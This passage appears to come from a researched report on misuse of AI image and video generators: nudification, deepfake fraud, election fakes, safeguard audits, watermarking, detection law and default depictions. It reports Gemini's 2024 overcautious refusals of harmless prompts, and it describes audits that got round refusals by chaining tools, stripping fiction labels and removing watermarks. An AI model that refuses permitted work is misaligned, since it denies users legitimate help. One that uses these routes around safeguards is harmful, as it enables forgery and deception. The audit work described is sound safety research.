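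Such swings are a reason not to treat the counts as a measure of how much offenders produce. Analysts miss pictures that stay on someone's computer or circulate in encrypted chats, and they may mistake a realistic enough fake for a photograph. One large collection can add hundreds of files to a year's total. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* cautions that the images counted don't necessarily show different children, because some creators generate large sets of pictures of the same child. The totals also don't identify which models made the material, so they can't show whether any developer's safeguards are working.

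Report Remove lets under-18s in the UK ask for help getting sexual images of themselves taken offline. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports about images that the children believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) points out that some of these images may come from ordinary editing software. The figures don't include children who are too ashamed to report or don't know the image exists.

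### Why the picture doesn't settle the matter

Making a model unable to undress people is difficult because the same skill has many legitimate uses. Image editors commonly rely on inpainting, in which the model erases part of a picture and generates new content that fits both the request and the surrounding pixels. Photo software uses this to remove a passer-by or extend a background.

An online shop can use an image-editing model to show a customer in a different coat. The model has to preserve her face and pose, estimate the shape of her body under her old clothes and draw the new ones over it. If the shop sells swimwear, the result is close to what users asked Grok to make. A surgeon might use the same technique to show a patient how she could look after breast reconstruction. These edits are acceptable because the person shown has agreed to them, but that agreement can't be detected in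 the image itself.

A filter that sees only the picture and the request can therefore do no more than estimate how often people who make such requests lack consent. Let p be that share, H the average harm of a picture made without consent and B the average benefit of one made with it. Blocking every request of this kind is then the better policy if

p · H > (1 − p) · B

For requests to turn a holiday snapshot into a nude, p might be 0.95. Blocking is then right unless the benefit is more than 19 times the harm, which is hard to imagine. For swimwear edits in a shop's app, p might be 0.05, and blocking is right only if the harm is more than 19 times the benefit. Both values of p are invented, but they show why a flat ban on nudes of real people is easy to defend, unlike a ban on bikini images.

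The Grok case was easier than this problem in one important respect, because the available information included evidence that the person pictured hadn't consented. A request made in reply to a stranger's photograph is evidence that she hasn't agreed, and in Reuters' tests the users also indicated that the subjects hadn't.

A child can't consent to a sexual image, so what's uncertain is the person's age, which a picture shows only approximately. A cautious developer would block sexual content whenever the person might be a minor and accept that this will wrongly block some images of adults.

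A company can also look for evidence of consent outside the picture, such as by requiring the person shown to approve the edit from her own account. This check reduces users' privacy somewhat and can't rule out that someone pressured her. Like filters, it works only where a company runs the model. Later tests of image editors can't confirm consent either, because researchers must decide in advance which requests to treat as consensual.

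### What the law prohibits

The European Union has put the duty mainly on suppliers of AI systems. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, by adding prohibitions that apply from December 2, 2026. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026), the prohibitions cover realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their freely given consent. They also cover child sexual abuse material.

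A company may not market a system for making such content, or one that lacks reasonable measures to prevent it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps*. The requirement for safety measures matters most for general-purpose editors, whose developers can truthfully say they built them for something else. Fines go up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

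The ban may not apply to the bikini edits that made Grok notorious, because a bikini covers the intimate parts. Canadian MPs faced the same gap this year when they extended a criminal bill to "nearly nude" images but voted down a proposal to cover sexualised or humiliating contexts. It is also unclear how far the EU ban applies to private users. The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images* reports that it covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose, but the AI Act as passed in 2024 exempts people from its duties on users when they act in a purely personal capacity. The Commission has published draft guidelines and is taking comments until January 8, 2027.

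The Take It Down Act of May 2025, a US federal law, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent, including a "digital forgery". A reasonable person must be unable to distinguish the forgery from an authentic picture, so the crime doesn't cover obvious fakes, however humiliating. If the image shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher meant to cause harm or that the publication did cause it. Since May 2026 online platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act doesn't prohibit making an image without publishing it, or supplying the tool used to make it.

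The UK has gone further against the person who makes the image. The amended Sexual Offences Act 2003 prohibits sharing, without consent, an image that shows or appears to show a person in an intimate state. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added offences for creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult. Ministers brought the creation offence into force in early 2026, after the Grok case. British law also treats breasts, buttocks or genitals as exposed if only underwear covers them or if they are visible through transparent clothing, so it covers many images that show no nudity in the ordinary sense. It is also a crime in the UK to adapt an AI model to produce child abuse material, or to distribute such a model.

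Enforcement of the EU ban has barely begun. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps (*EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, The Brussels Times, 2026). A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU (*EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online*, NewsIreland.EU, 2026). One day is too short to judge a law, but Vergnolle reasonably asks whether Europe needed a new prohibition when the Commission has yet to finish its case against X under the old rules.

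Models that people download and run themselves are the hardest to regulate, but authorities have some obvious places to start. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) finds that a disproportionate share of sexual AI video online comes from a few models, including the openly available Wan 2.x, and that a small number of platforms, including CivitAI, distribute most of the model variants.

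## What is known about fraud, impersonation and political fakes?

Fraudsters misuse generative models to impersonate a victim's boss or relative with cloned voices and faces, and propagandists misuse them to make pictures that they present as proof of things that never happened. Reports on the subject often mix three grades of evidence. A bank transfer made because of a faked video call is harm to an identified victim. A false picture that thousands of people share is a fake in circulation, and its effect is usually unknown. In an audit, researchers ask a tool for a fake, which shows only whether the tool would make one.

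### Money lost to cloned voices and faces

In January 2024 a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer. The worker suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with what looked and sounded like the finance chief and several colleagues, and made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about US$25 million. According to the Hong Kong police, everyone else on the call was fake, and the criminals had probably prepared the footage beforehand from public recordings. Arup later confirmed that the criminals had used fake voices and images. The call overcame the worker's suspicion of the written message, which fits the idea that fake text, audio and video are more convincing together. The public accounts don't identify the software used, so it's unclear whether any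 developer's safeguards failed.

Voice cloning in phone calls is harder to confirm because few people record their calls. In a much-cited case from 2019, the head of a British energy firm paid about €220,000 after a call from someone he took for his boss at the German parent company. The evidence that software imitated the boss's voice comes from the firm's insurer, which described what he heard.

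Official statistics don't show how common such thefts are. The US Federal Trade Commission received reports of $2.95 billion in losses to impostor scams in 2024, but that figure includes every scam in which someone pretended to be from a bank, a company or the government, with or without AI. Many victims never report their losses, so the figure isn't a firm upper limit on AI fraud either.

Resemble AI, a company that sells voice cloning and deepfake detection, has tried to count deepfake attacks. For the first half of 2026, it found 821 attacks in 1,760 news reports, with at least 15,736 documented victims, according to Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks* (2026). The count includes only attacks that journalists wrote about, which favours celebrities, politicians and scandals over private losses. A rise from one period to the next could simply mean that journalists became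 more interested.

Fraud against companies barely shows up in such a count. Resemble AI found only 15 corporate cases, 14 of which were each reported by a single publication, and suggests that companies keep quiet to protect their reputations and avoid regulators. Verified direct losses across all 821 attacks totaled $6.95 million, just over a quarter of what Arup lost in a single attack.

The tally's larger numbers need even more caution. Resemble AI links Grok to 87% of the roughly 3.46 million files that it could count and attribute to a tool. The Center for Countering Digital Hate had extrapolated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days. Three million is 87% of 3.46 million, so the percentage may rest largely on that estimate. Resemble AI also puts the potential reach of the press coverage at 292.8 billion, about 35 times the world's population, so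 it must have counted the same readers again for each article. The company released the report with a new detector, so it had a commercial reason to make the problem look large.

### Political fakes in circulation

The best-documented political case in the United States also involved a cloned voice. On the eve of New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, robocalls imitating President Biden urged voters to "save your vote" for the general election. The Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024) reports that the fake audio cost about $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make. Steve Kramer, a political operative, admitted commissioning the calls. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, but a jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025. No one knows how many voters stayed home because of the calls.

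Generated pictures have circulated since then as evidence of real events. After immigration agents killed two people in Minneapolis in early 2026, a fake photograph misrepresented the killing of one of them, Alex Pretti, by showing him on his knees with an agent's pistol at his head. According to Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool* (2026), mainstream news media and at least one US lawmaker spread the picture.

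Other political fakes depict people who don't exist. Utah Public Radio's *Here's how AI can misinform voters* (2026) describes accounts identified by a Purdue University laboratory, most of which featured attractive AI-generated influencers promoting President Trump. A false persona may influence people without making a claim that a fact-checker could test. But these are only the accounts the laboratory happened to find, so we can't use them to estimate what share of political posts comes from such accounts.

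In late October, fact-checkers at the news agency AFP debunked a clip in which a supposed former student accused the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico of sexual misconduct. The clip was probably altered with AI and bore the hallmarks of a Russian campaign. Arab News' *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports that Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation when NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, asked about it. Making the clip was misuse. Repeating the accusation was a separate error by the chatbots, since their developers wanted accurate answers and NewsGuard hadn't instructed them to lie. When AFP repeated the test after fact-checkers had widely debunked the claim, the tools cited those fact-checks.

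Such fakes are easy to find, but most election falsehoods don't use them. Infobae (2026) reports that NewsGuard identified 30 viral falsehoods about the midterms after February 2026, and that 23% of them, about seven, came with AI-generated pictures. Fakes can also be written. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 of their stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. OpenAI detected and stopped the operation.

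The last presidential election suggests that a visible fake doesn't necessarily have a large effect. In October 2024, *Apocalypse later?* (Jackson and Conroy, 2024) reported that few deepfakes had had the feared impact and that people treated most of them more like memes than evidence. PolitiFact points out that prominent people could spread falsehoods without AI. Trump repeatedly claimed in speeches that illegal immigrants were being brought in to vote, and by October more than half of Americans said they were worried about noncitizens voting. Generators have become much better since then. The reports on the 2026 fakes all date from before the vote on November 3, so they can't show whether a fake changed any result.

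### Two audits with opposite results

In October 2026 NewsGuard asked ChatGPT Images 2.5, then OpenAI's newest image system, for incriminating pictures of ten Democratic and ten Republican candidates. The system complied with 16 of the 20 requests. One picture showed Ashley Hinson, the Republican Senate candidate in Iowa, at a party with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, although there is no evidence that they ever met. OpenAI told NewsGuard that it prohibits election interference and acts against users who attempt it.

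Twenty requests are too few to give a precise failure rate. If they were a random sample of such requests, the true rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 92%. NewsGuard chose the requests by hand, which adds uncertainty that this range doesn't include. The test also doesn't cover Images 2.6, which OpenAI released the day after the election.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, got a very different result from ChatGPT in the same month. Its researchers had tested image generators in the spring with requests based on familiar conspiracy theories, such as one for an image of a person stuffing ballots into a drop box. Every tool produced convincing fakes. When they repeated the requests in October, ChatGPT consistently drew cartoons. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) concludes that only one of the six generators'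 developers had made real safety improvements.

Infobae suggests that the contrast could be explained by NewsGuard using a newer generator and focusing on real people. The choice of requests is the better explanation, since Images 2.5 had already been out for several weeks when the Brennan Center ran its October test. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the company's cartoon rule applies to pictures that depict election interference or may discourage voting. The rule therefore does not cover a picture of a candidate at a party with Epstein.

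A simple formula shows how much the mix of requests matters. Let s be the share of requests for compromising pictures of real candidates, f₁ the failure rate on those and f₂ the failure rate on scenes of election fraud. Then

overall failure rate = s · f₁ + (1 − s) · f₂

Suppose f₁ is 80% and f₂ is zero. Three auditors could then test the same model without error and report different rates. One who asks only about candidates reports 80%, one who asks only about ballot fraud reports zero, and one who splits the requests evenly reports 40%.

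OpenAI's safeguards used to be weaker against false claims about voting than against pictures of candidates. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) ran 40 requests on each of four image tools and got election disinformation in 41% of the 160 runs. The rate was 59% for pictures promoting false claims about voting, such as ballots in a dumpster. But Inc.'s *Watchdog Group Says OpenAI and Microsoft AI Tools Can Create Election Misinformation* notes that ChatGPT Plus blocked every request for a picture of a candidate. Greene et al. (2025) cite OpenAI's figure that ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests to depict members of the two main tickets in the month before the 2024 election.

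Refusing to draw certain named people is a crude rule, but a program can apply it without judging what the picture means. OpenAI later relaxed it. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that when researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center requested images of 15 public figures at a protest, GPT-4o's image generator allowed about half, Grok allowed anything, and Sora was highly restricted. Being shown at a protest is less damaging than being shown at a party with Epstein, so these tests don't measure a trend. But they suggest that between 2024 and 2026 OpenAI moved from restricting who appears in a picture to restricting what it shows.

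NewsGuard's result is also hard to compare with the 1.64% failure rate in OpenAI's mixed category for Images 2.5. OpenAI's automated labelling may have classed a party photograph with no nudity or violence as harmless. The gap could therefore reflect different definitions of failure as much as different requests.

### Partial refusals and other tools

In its spring tests, the Brennan Center also asked chatbots to write a hundred prompts for creating fake evidence of election fraud, according to Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study (Hendrix, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*). Most refused, but Grok wrote the prompts, with a note that election disinformation wasn't on its list of forbidden activities. If that list reflects what Grok's developer wanted, the gap was in the developer's specification of what the model should refuse.

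Other tools' refusals were easy to get around. One version of ChatGPT would make a fake Department of Homeland Security memo only with a label marking it as fictional, and it wouldn't remove the label. The faster version removed it on request. OpenAI had closed this gap by October. Runway, a video and image generator, drew the mail-ballot scene the researchers wanted but replaced the ballots with ordinary letters. The researchers then uploaded the picture to Gemini, which put the ballots back. A developer that tests only its own product can't see this failure, because each tool's step looked fairly harmless by itself.

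Two tools became more permissive between the spring and October. Gemini stopped putting a visible watermark on its pictures, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting, with some garbled text, that it had refused to make in April. These are single examples from Ahmed, who doesn't give failure rates, so they are weak evidence of how often either tool fails.

Audits of other formats have found similar weaknesses. In NewsGuard's October 2025 test, the now discontinued Sora produced false clips for 80% of requests based on invented news. NewsGuard also prompted voice assistants to read out false claims (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026, *Risky AI*). ChatGPT Voice did so 45% of the time and Google's Gemini Live 50%, while Amazon's Alexa+ declined every time.

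The German newsroom CORRECTIV asked chatbots for fake news reports, including screenshots in the style of well-known outlets. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots will happily create fake news articles* reports that ChatGPT made the most convincing ones. In one case, ChatGPT refused to write the misleading text but still generated the accompanying picture. Fakes of this kind have also been used outside tests at least once, when a post made with ChatGPT in the style of a large German broadcaster briefly fooled people online.

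### The liar's dividend

Politicians can dismiss genuine recordings as fake, a benefit of deepfakes known as the liar's dividend. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to invent the crowd at one of her rallies, although thousands of people had been there and journalists had taken their own photographs. Jackson and Conroy point out that the tactic is usually used to avoid blame for something the speaker did, whereas Trump used it to deny that his opponent was popular.

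That case shows a politician making the claim, but not how many people believed it. The work of Schiff and colleagues is still the best evidence that false denials can win support, at least against written reports. A denial may win support by making undecided people unsure what happened, or by giving supporters a reason to rally round a politician who seems to be under attack.

The uncertainty isn't always foolish. In the example of the councillor accused of taking a bribe, the rule for updating a belief is

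odds of guilt after the video = odds before × P(video | guilty) / P(video | innocent)

The last two terms are the chances that such a video would appear if she were guilty and if she were innocent. Suppose that 5% of councillors take bribes, that someone films one in five of those who do, and that forgers target one councillor in a thousand. A video then raises the probability of guilt from 5% to about 91%. If forgers instead target one councillor in 20, the same video raises it only to about 20%. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that viewers can't tell a forgery from a real film. Under that assumption, fakes of innocent councillors help guilty ones by making real videos weaker evidence.

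Rebutting a false denial requires evidence that the recording is genuine. Fake detectors aren't enough, because none catches every fake and a politician can always claim that this one slipped through. Independent recordings of the same event, like the journalists' photographs of Harris's crowd, work better. Some cameras also sign pictures as they take them, using the first of the techniques below.

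### How provenance marks work

A provenance mark records that AI generated or edited a file. In an image file, it can be signed metadata stored alongside the picture or a watermark hidden in the picture itself.

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. When a tool makes a picture, it writes a record of which software made the picture and what edits followed. It then calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the picture, and signs the record and the hash with the operator's secret key. A viewer's software can check the signature with the matching public key, then recalculate the hash and compare it with the signed one. A forger can't change the record or attach it to another picture without causing one of these checks to fail.

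But anyone can delete the record. A screenshot copies the pixels but not the metadata, and many websites strip metadata from uploaded files. The result is an ordinary picture with no sign that anything is missing.

A hidden watermark avoids this problem by changing the pixels very slightly. In a simple version, the developer assigns each pixel i a secret value wᵢ, which is +1 for half the pixels and −1 for the other half, scattered at random. The program adds a small multiple α of that value to the brightness xᵢ:

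yᵢ = xᵢ + α · wᵢ

The detector multiplies each pixel of a suspect picture by its secret value and takes the average. In an unmarked picture the positive and negative terms nearly cancel, so the average is close to zero, while in a marked picture it is close to α. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 255 and varies by about 50 from pixel to pixel, and α is 1, which is too small for anyone to notice. With a million pixels, chance moves the average by only about 50/√1,000,000 = 0.05, so the marked picture's average of about 1 is 20 times the normal variation. Even half the picture would be enough, provided the detector can determine its position in the original.

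Google's watermark, SynthID, uses trained neural networks and is more complicated, but it also spreads a faint signal over the whole picture. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it would add SynthID to its images alongside C2PA metadata. It describes the two as complementary, because the watermark can survive a screenshot while the metadata can hold more information. OpenAI also says provenance tools "aren't a complete solution" to deception in elections.

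A forger can weaken a watermark by adding noise to the picture and having a diffusion model redraw it. The new picture looks almost the same, but the pattern of tiny changes that made up the watermark may be gone. Someone who runs an open model can leave out the watermark entirely. A forger might also copy a watermark onto a genuine photograph, which would help a liar dismiss it as fake. A valid mark is therefore useful evidence that a particular tool made a file, but a missing mark is little evidence either way.

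### What detection tests show

People often ask chatbots whether a picture is real, and chatbots have been bad at answering. The Brennan Center's researchers showed several chatbots the fakes they had made. Norden says the chatbots often called the pictures real, even ones the same chatbots had generated, and sometimes credited them to actual photographers. A chatbot that looks only at a picture's content has to guess from visible clues, and good generators leave few of them.

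Gemini did better in August, when it began to read the metadata of uploaded pictures. It also became less confident, and told users that metadata is only one piece of information. In October, *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found that most chatbots still weren't looking for the digital labels. Companies could fix this far more easily than they could teach a model to recognise fakes from their appearance.

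A chatbot that can detect provenance marks may detect only those of its own company. OpenAI's public verification tool, for example, looks for SynthID watermarks from OpenAI and displays any C2PA metadata it finds. A journalist with a picture of unknown origin might have to try several companies' tools. Labels on social networks can also be easy to evade. Waldman, the Brennan Center's president, describes how Norden and a software expert took less than 30 seconds to remove the watermarks that Meta's labelling system relied on.

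Detectors that don't rely on watermarks look for statistical traces of a generator or for physical errors, such as shadows that fall the wrong way. Resemble AI says its new detector, DETECT-World, was 95.8% accurate on images and 98.2% accurate on video in the company's own tests. Nobody outside the company has confirmed these figures.

Even if the figure for images is right, most of the pictures the detector flags could be genuine. Suppose it is right 95.8% of the time on both fake and genuine pictures, and 1% of the pictures on a website are fake. Of 10,000 pictures, it would correctly flag about 96 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag about 416 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so more than four in five flagged pictures would be genuine. A politician caught misbehaving in a genuine photograph could cite one of those false alarms as independent proof that someone faked it.

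### Labelling duties

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on August 2, 2026. It requires companies to put provenance data into the images their tools generate and to offer the public free tools for detecting those images. Norden complains that the law doesn't require marks that other companies' tools can read. More than 20 US states require a disclaimer on AI-generated media intended to influence voting, and Utah is one of two that also require it in the file's metadata. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, co-director of the Purdue laboratory, says many accounts don't label their synthetic content.

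In the European Union, the labelling duties in Article 50 of the AI Act have applied since August 2, 2026. Developers of systems that generate text, audio, images or video must add machine-readable marks to the output so that software can detect it as artificial. The marks must be effective, robust and compatible with different systems, as far as is technically feasible. The amending law that added the ban on nudification tools gave developers of systems already on the market until December 2, 2026 to comply with the marking duty.

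Anyone who uses a system to make a deepfake has a separate duty to disclose that AI generated or altered it. For obvious satire, fiction and art, a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work is enough. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a disclosure, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

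The disclosure duty doesn't cover a private person who posts a fake for purely personal reasons. The developer's duty still applies to the tool that person used, so the file should carry a machine-readable mark even if the person says nothing. Viewers may never learn of the mark, because the platform may strip it out or not check for it. Even a viewer who sees a warning may rely on the video anyway, as many did in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments.

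## How can anyone specify what a picture should show?

A developer must decide what an acceptable picture of a doctor is before training a model to draw one, and the user's request rarely helps. A user who types "a doctor" leaves open the doctor's age, sex, skin colour, build, clothes and expression, as well as the room, the light, the camera angle and the decade. Such a request is underspecified, meaning many different outputs would satisfy it equally well.

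If each of these ten features had only four possible values, the number of pictures that fit the request would be

4¹⁰ = 1,048,576

The figure is only illustrative. Real features have more than four values, and they constrain one another. A设定 in the 1890s, for example, rules out fluorescent light. But the figure does show why a slightly longer prompt helps so little. A user who specifies three of the ten features still leaves 4⁷, or 16,384, combinations. A video clip might have ten more features, such as movement, background noise and tone of voice, which would bring the total to 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion.

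A written answer can leave nearly all visual details open. A novelist can introduce a doctor without mentioning skin colour. Text does force some choices, as when a German writer has to pick between *Arzt* (a male doctor) and *Ärztin* (a female doctor), but an image generator has to decide every visible feature in every picture, whether or not the user cares about it.

One remedy is for the model to ask the user. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, recommends clarifying questions "as appropriate" where a model might misunderstand its task. But if each yes-or-no answer halves the possibilities, narrowing 1,048,576 pictures to one takes 20 questions, and few people would answer that many to get a picture of a doctor. The model therefore needs defaults. Users can correct the result with a follow-up request, but only if they notice what the model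 has filled in.

### Four portraits of a doctor

Suppose an image generator returns four portraits for each request, and 80% of the doctors in its training images are men. If it reproduces that share and draws each portrait independently, the probability that all four are men is 0.8⁴, about 0.41. If the share were 50%, the probability would be 0.5⁴, about 0.06.

A user who gets four men therefore can't tell much about the generator, because a balanced one would return four men about once in 16 requests. An auditor who asks for 20 portraits and gets 16 men learns more, because a balanced generator would produce 16 or more men only about 0.6% of the time, while one that draws men 80% of the time would average 16.

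Measuring how often a generator's pictures of doctors show a particular group is much easier than deciding how often they should. A developer could copy the share in the training data and avoid choosing a number. But that share depends on what people photographed, drew and uploaded, not on who practises medicine, so copying it is less neutral than it looks. The generator may also fail to reproduce the share. If 80% of the doctors in the data belong to one group, a generator that always draws the most typical doctor will show that group 100% of the time.

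Copying the population is easier to defend, because anyone can check the result against official statistics. But the developer has to choose which population to copy. The share of women among doctors differs between countries and age groups, and the model often doesn't know where someone will use the picture. For many requests, such as "a friendly neighbour", no statistics exist. Even accurate shares can disappoint people. If a minority makes up 2% of a country's doctors, a user from that minority would see, on average, one doctor from their own group in every 50 portraits.

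Equal shares avoid that problem, and they're easy to test for. But with ethnic groups, the developer has to decide which groups to count, and the usual lists differ from country to country. If the list has five groups, each gets 20% of the portraits, whether it makes up 1% of the population or 70%. Equal probabilities also don't guarantee balanced sets. A generator that draws men half the time and women half the time will return two of each in only six out of 16 sets of four, on average, so a developer who wants every set balanced has to plan the four portraits together. Most seriously, equal shares falsify any scene from a time or place where the real shares were very unequal.

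### What went wrong with Gemini in 2024

Google ran into this last problem in February 2024, three weeks after adding an image generator to its chatbot Gemini. Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024) describes the outrage over pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over Gemini's apparent refusal to draw white people. Google stopped generating pictures of people. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) names Elon Musk among the critics who called the company "woke".

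Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explains in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned Gemini's image generator to avoid known problems, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people. Google also wanted variety, because its users come from all over the world and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may want to see a range of people. But a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should produce what it describes.

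Google intended the model to show a range of people by default but not in every case, and Raghavan said the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, the model became much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts because it wrongly classified them as sensitive. This could explain the refusals to draw white people, if the model treated any mention of race as a warning sign. Raghavan denies that Google wanted the model to refuse pictures of any group.

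The historical pictures were a case of misalignment, since users hadn't asked for Black Nazi soldiers and Google didn't want them. The model may well have done what its tuning rewarded; if so, the specification was at fault. Raghavan doesn't say whether the tuning changed a model or only the prompts that Gemini passed to its separate image generator, Imagen 2. Rewriting prompts is common. In 2024, ChatGPT removed the names of elected officials from some requests before passing them to DALL·E 3. A user who can't see the rewritten prompt can't tell why the picture differs from the request.

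A better rule would let the context of a request outweigh the default:

share in the pictures ∝ default share × fit with the context

Suppose the default gives four ethnic groups 25% each. If someone asks for "a doctor", all four fit about equally well, so the shares stay at 25%. If someone asks for a German soldier in 1943, white soldiers might get a fit of 1 and each of the other groups might get 0.001. White soldiers then appear in 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.001), or about 99.7%, of the pictures.

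The difficulty is that the numbers for fit come from the training data. The model uses the same data to learn what German soldiers looked like and that 80% of doctors are men. The developer wants it to keep the first pattern and correct the second, but the counts don't show whether a pattern came from history or from photographers' habits. Vikings are an easy case, but a surgeon in Chicago in 1965 is harder because the real shares were unequal without being close to zero, and surviving pictures may exaggerate the imbalance.

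Such a rule would suit the "guideline" category in OpenAI's Model Spec, which covers defaults that context can override even if the user doesn't mention them. For example, a user who asks a model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. Similarly, the word "Viking" in a prompt could override a guideline to show a range of people. Writing this down would let the people who train and test a model know that historical prompts need checking, though it wouldn't give the model the judgement to recognise every one.

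Google promised extensive testing before it would again let users generate pictures of people, but Raghavan's post did not set out a new rule. The feature returned in August 2024 with a newer generator, Imagen 3, at first for paying subscribers. Google has since moved to the Nano Banana models, so the episode does not show how its current tools behave.

### Ballot fraud in four forms

The details a request leaves out matter more when the picture shows someone doing wrong. Suppose a user wants material claiming that election workers in a certain county stuffed ballot boxes, which never happened.

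If the user asks for an essay, the model can attribute the claim to the people who make it and add that no evidence supports it. Readers can find the sentence containing the accusation and check it. The essay can also refer to "workers" without describing any of them.

A cartoon about an election needs a figure at the ballot box, but the figure can be a fox in a waistcoat. Most readers will take the drawing as an opinion, even if they think the opinion is unfair.

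A photorealistic image of a false claim has to show a particular person, with a face, a sex and a skin colour, in a particular room, even if the user specified none of these. If the model draws a Black woman, the picture adds a racial accusation to the claim, and if it gives her a party's cap, it adds a partisan one. The word "allegedly" can only go in a caption, which the next person to share the picture can crop out.

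A news-style clip adds a presenter, a station's logo and perhaps a date, which imply that a newsroom has checked the story. Even if the presenter's script were careful and the footage had no sound, the clip as a whole would still present the fraud as established.

A rule against false statements about elections suits an essay, which consists of statements. Applying the rule to a photograph would first require a theory of what counts as a false statement in a photograph. A rule that fiction must carry a label also works for an essay, where the label is part of the text, but it works less well for a picture that people copy without its caption. A ban on photorealism would cover the photograph but not the essay, and it would do little about a cartoon poster with the wrong closing time for the polls, which misleads voters as effectively as a photograph would.

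The argument for separate rules for pictures is that a picture can't easily include a qualification, and that the model has to invent incriminating details that an essay could leave out. This argument doesn't depend on pictures persuading better than text, and most of the experiments with fakes have not found that they do.

### OpenAI's rule for election scenes

On October 20, 2026, two weeks before the US midterm elections, OpenAI announced its cartoon rule for pictures that depict election interference or may discourage voting. This "image stylization" is meant to reduce the risk that people mistake an imagined scene for documentary evidence, while still allowing illustration and social commentary. OpenAI's bans on election interference and on discouraging people from voting still apply to cartoons.

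The rule seems to have worked on simple requests. For Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT has a clever new way to fight back against election deepfakes* (2026), a reporter asked for a photorealistic picture of someone stuffing official mail ballots into a drop box, and ChatGPT returned an illustration. When he asked again for a photorealistic version, it returned an improved illustration. Two attempts by one person are weak evidence, but they agree with the Brennan Center's results from the same month. Both tests came before OpenAI released Images 2.6.

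There is a good case for the rule. A teacher who wants to illustrate a lesson on electoral fraud can still use a cartoon, whereas a refusal would provide nothing. The system also doesn't have to guess the user's motives or find out whether a particular fraud took place, because it treats honest and dishonest users the same way. Developers can test compliance fairly easily, since people agree much more readily on whether a picture looks like a photograph than on whether it is misleading.

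Stylisation is also milder than OpenAI's 2024 refusals to make pictures of candidates. The change follows a wider preference in the company's rules for text. A cartoon of ballot stuffing is roughly the visual equivalent of the "safe completions" that OpenAI has trained its models to favour since GPT-5, in which the model briefly explains what it can't do and then helps as much as the rules permit.

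Much of the harm falls on satire, some of which depends on looking real, at least for a moment. In the 1930s John Heartfield attacked the Nazis with photomontages, which combined parts of real photographs into impossible scenes. The same ideas would have had less force as pen drawings. Satirists can no longer get ChatGPT to make a deadpan photograph of a politician carrying off a ballot box, even if nobody could mistake it for news.

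The rule also restricts journalists, because its wording covers true stories as well as false ones. In North Carolina in 2018, a political operative ran an illegal absentee-ballot operation that led the state to order a new congressional election. A film-maker who wanted a realistic reconstruction of it would get a cartoon, as would a newspaper that wanted to show readers how convincing a fake can be. The rule probably harms news reporting less than satire, since a careful editor would hesitate to print a photorealistic reconstruction that readers could mistake for a photograph.

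The phrase "may discourage voting" could also cover many ordinary images. Long queues outside a polling station are a normal subject for election photographs, but they may well deter some voters, as may a flooded road or a police car by the entrance. OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how the system treats such scenes. If it stylises all of them, it affects much ordinary illustration, but if it doesn't, a propagandist can use them to keep people at home.

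The rule also doesn't prevent someone from taking the cartoon to another company's tool and asking for a realistic version, much as the Brennan Center's researchers used Gemini to finish what Runway wouldn't generate. Stylisation makes forgery take more effort, which may deter casual users but not an organised campaign.

### What developers have written about pictures

Rules for pictures are harder to find than rules for conversation. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that a public document about intended behaviour gives people something concrete to examine, question and improve. The Model Spec does this well for text. Its definitions include generating images as an example of what a model can do with a tool, and some of its rules cover generated images explicitly. But many of its rules and examples fit a written answer better than a picture.

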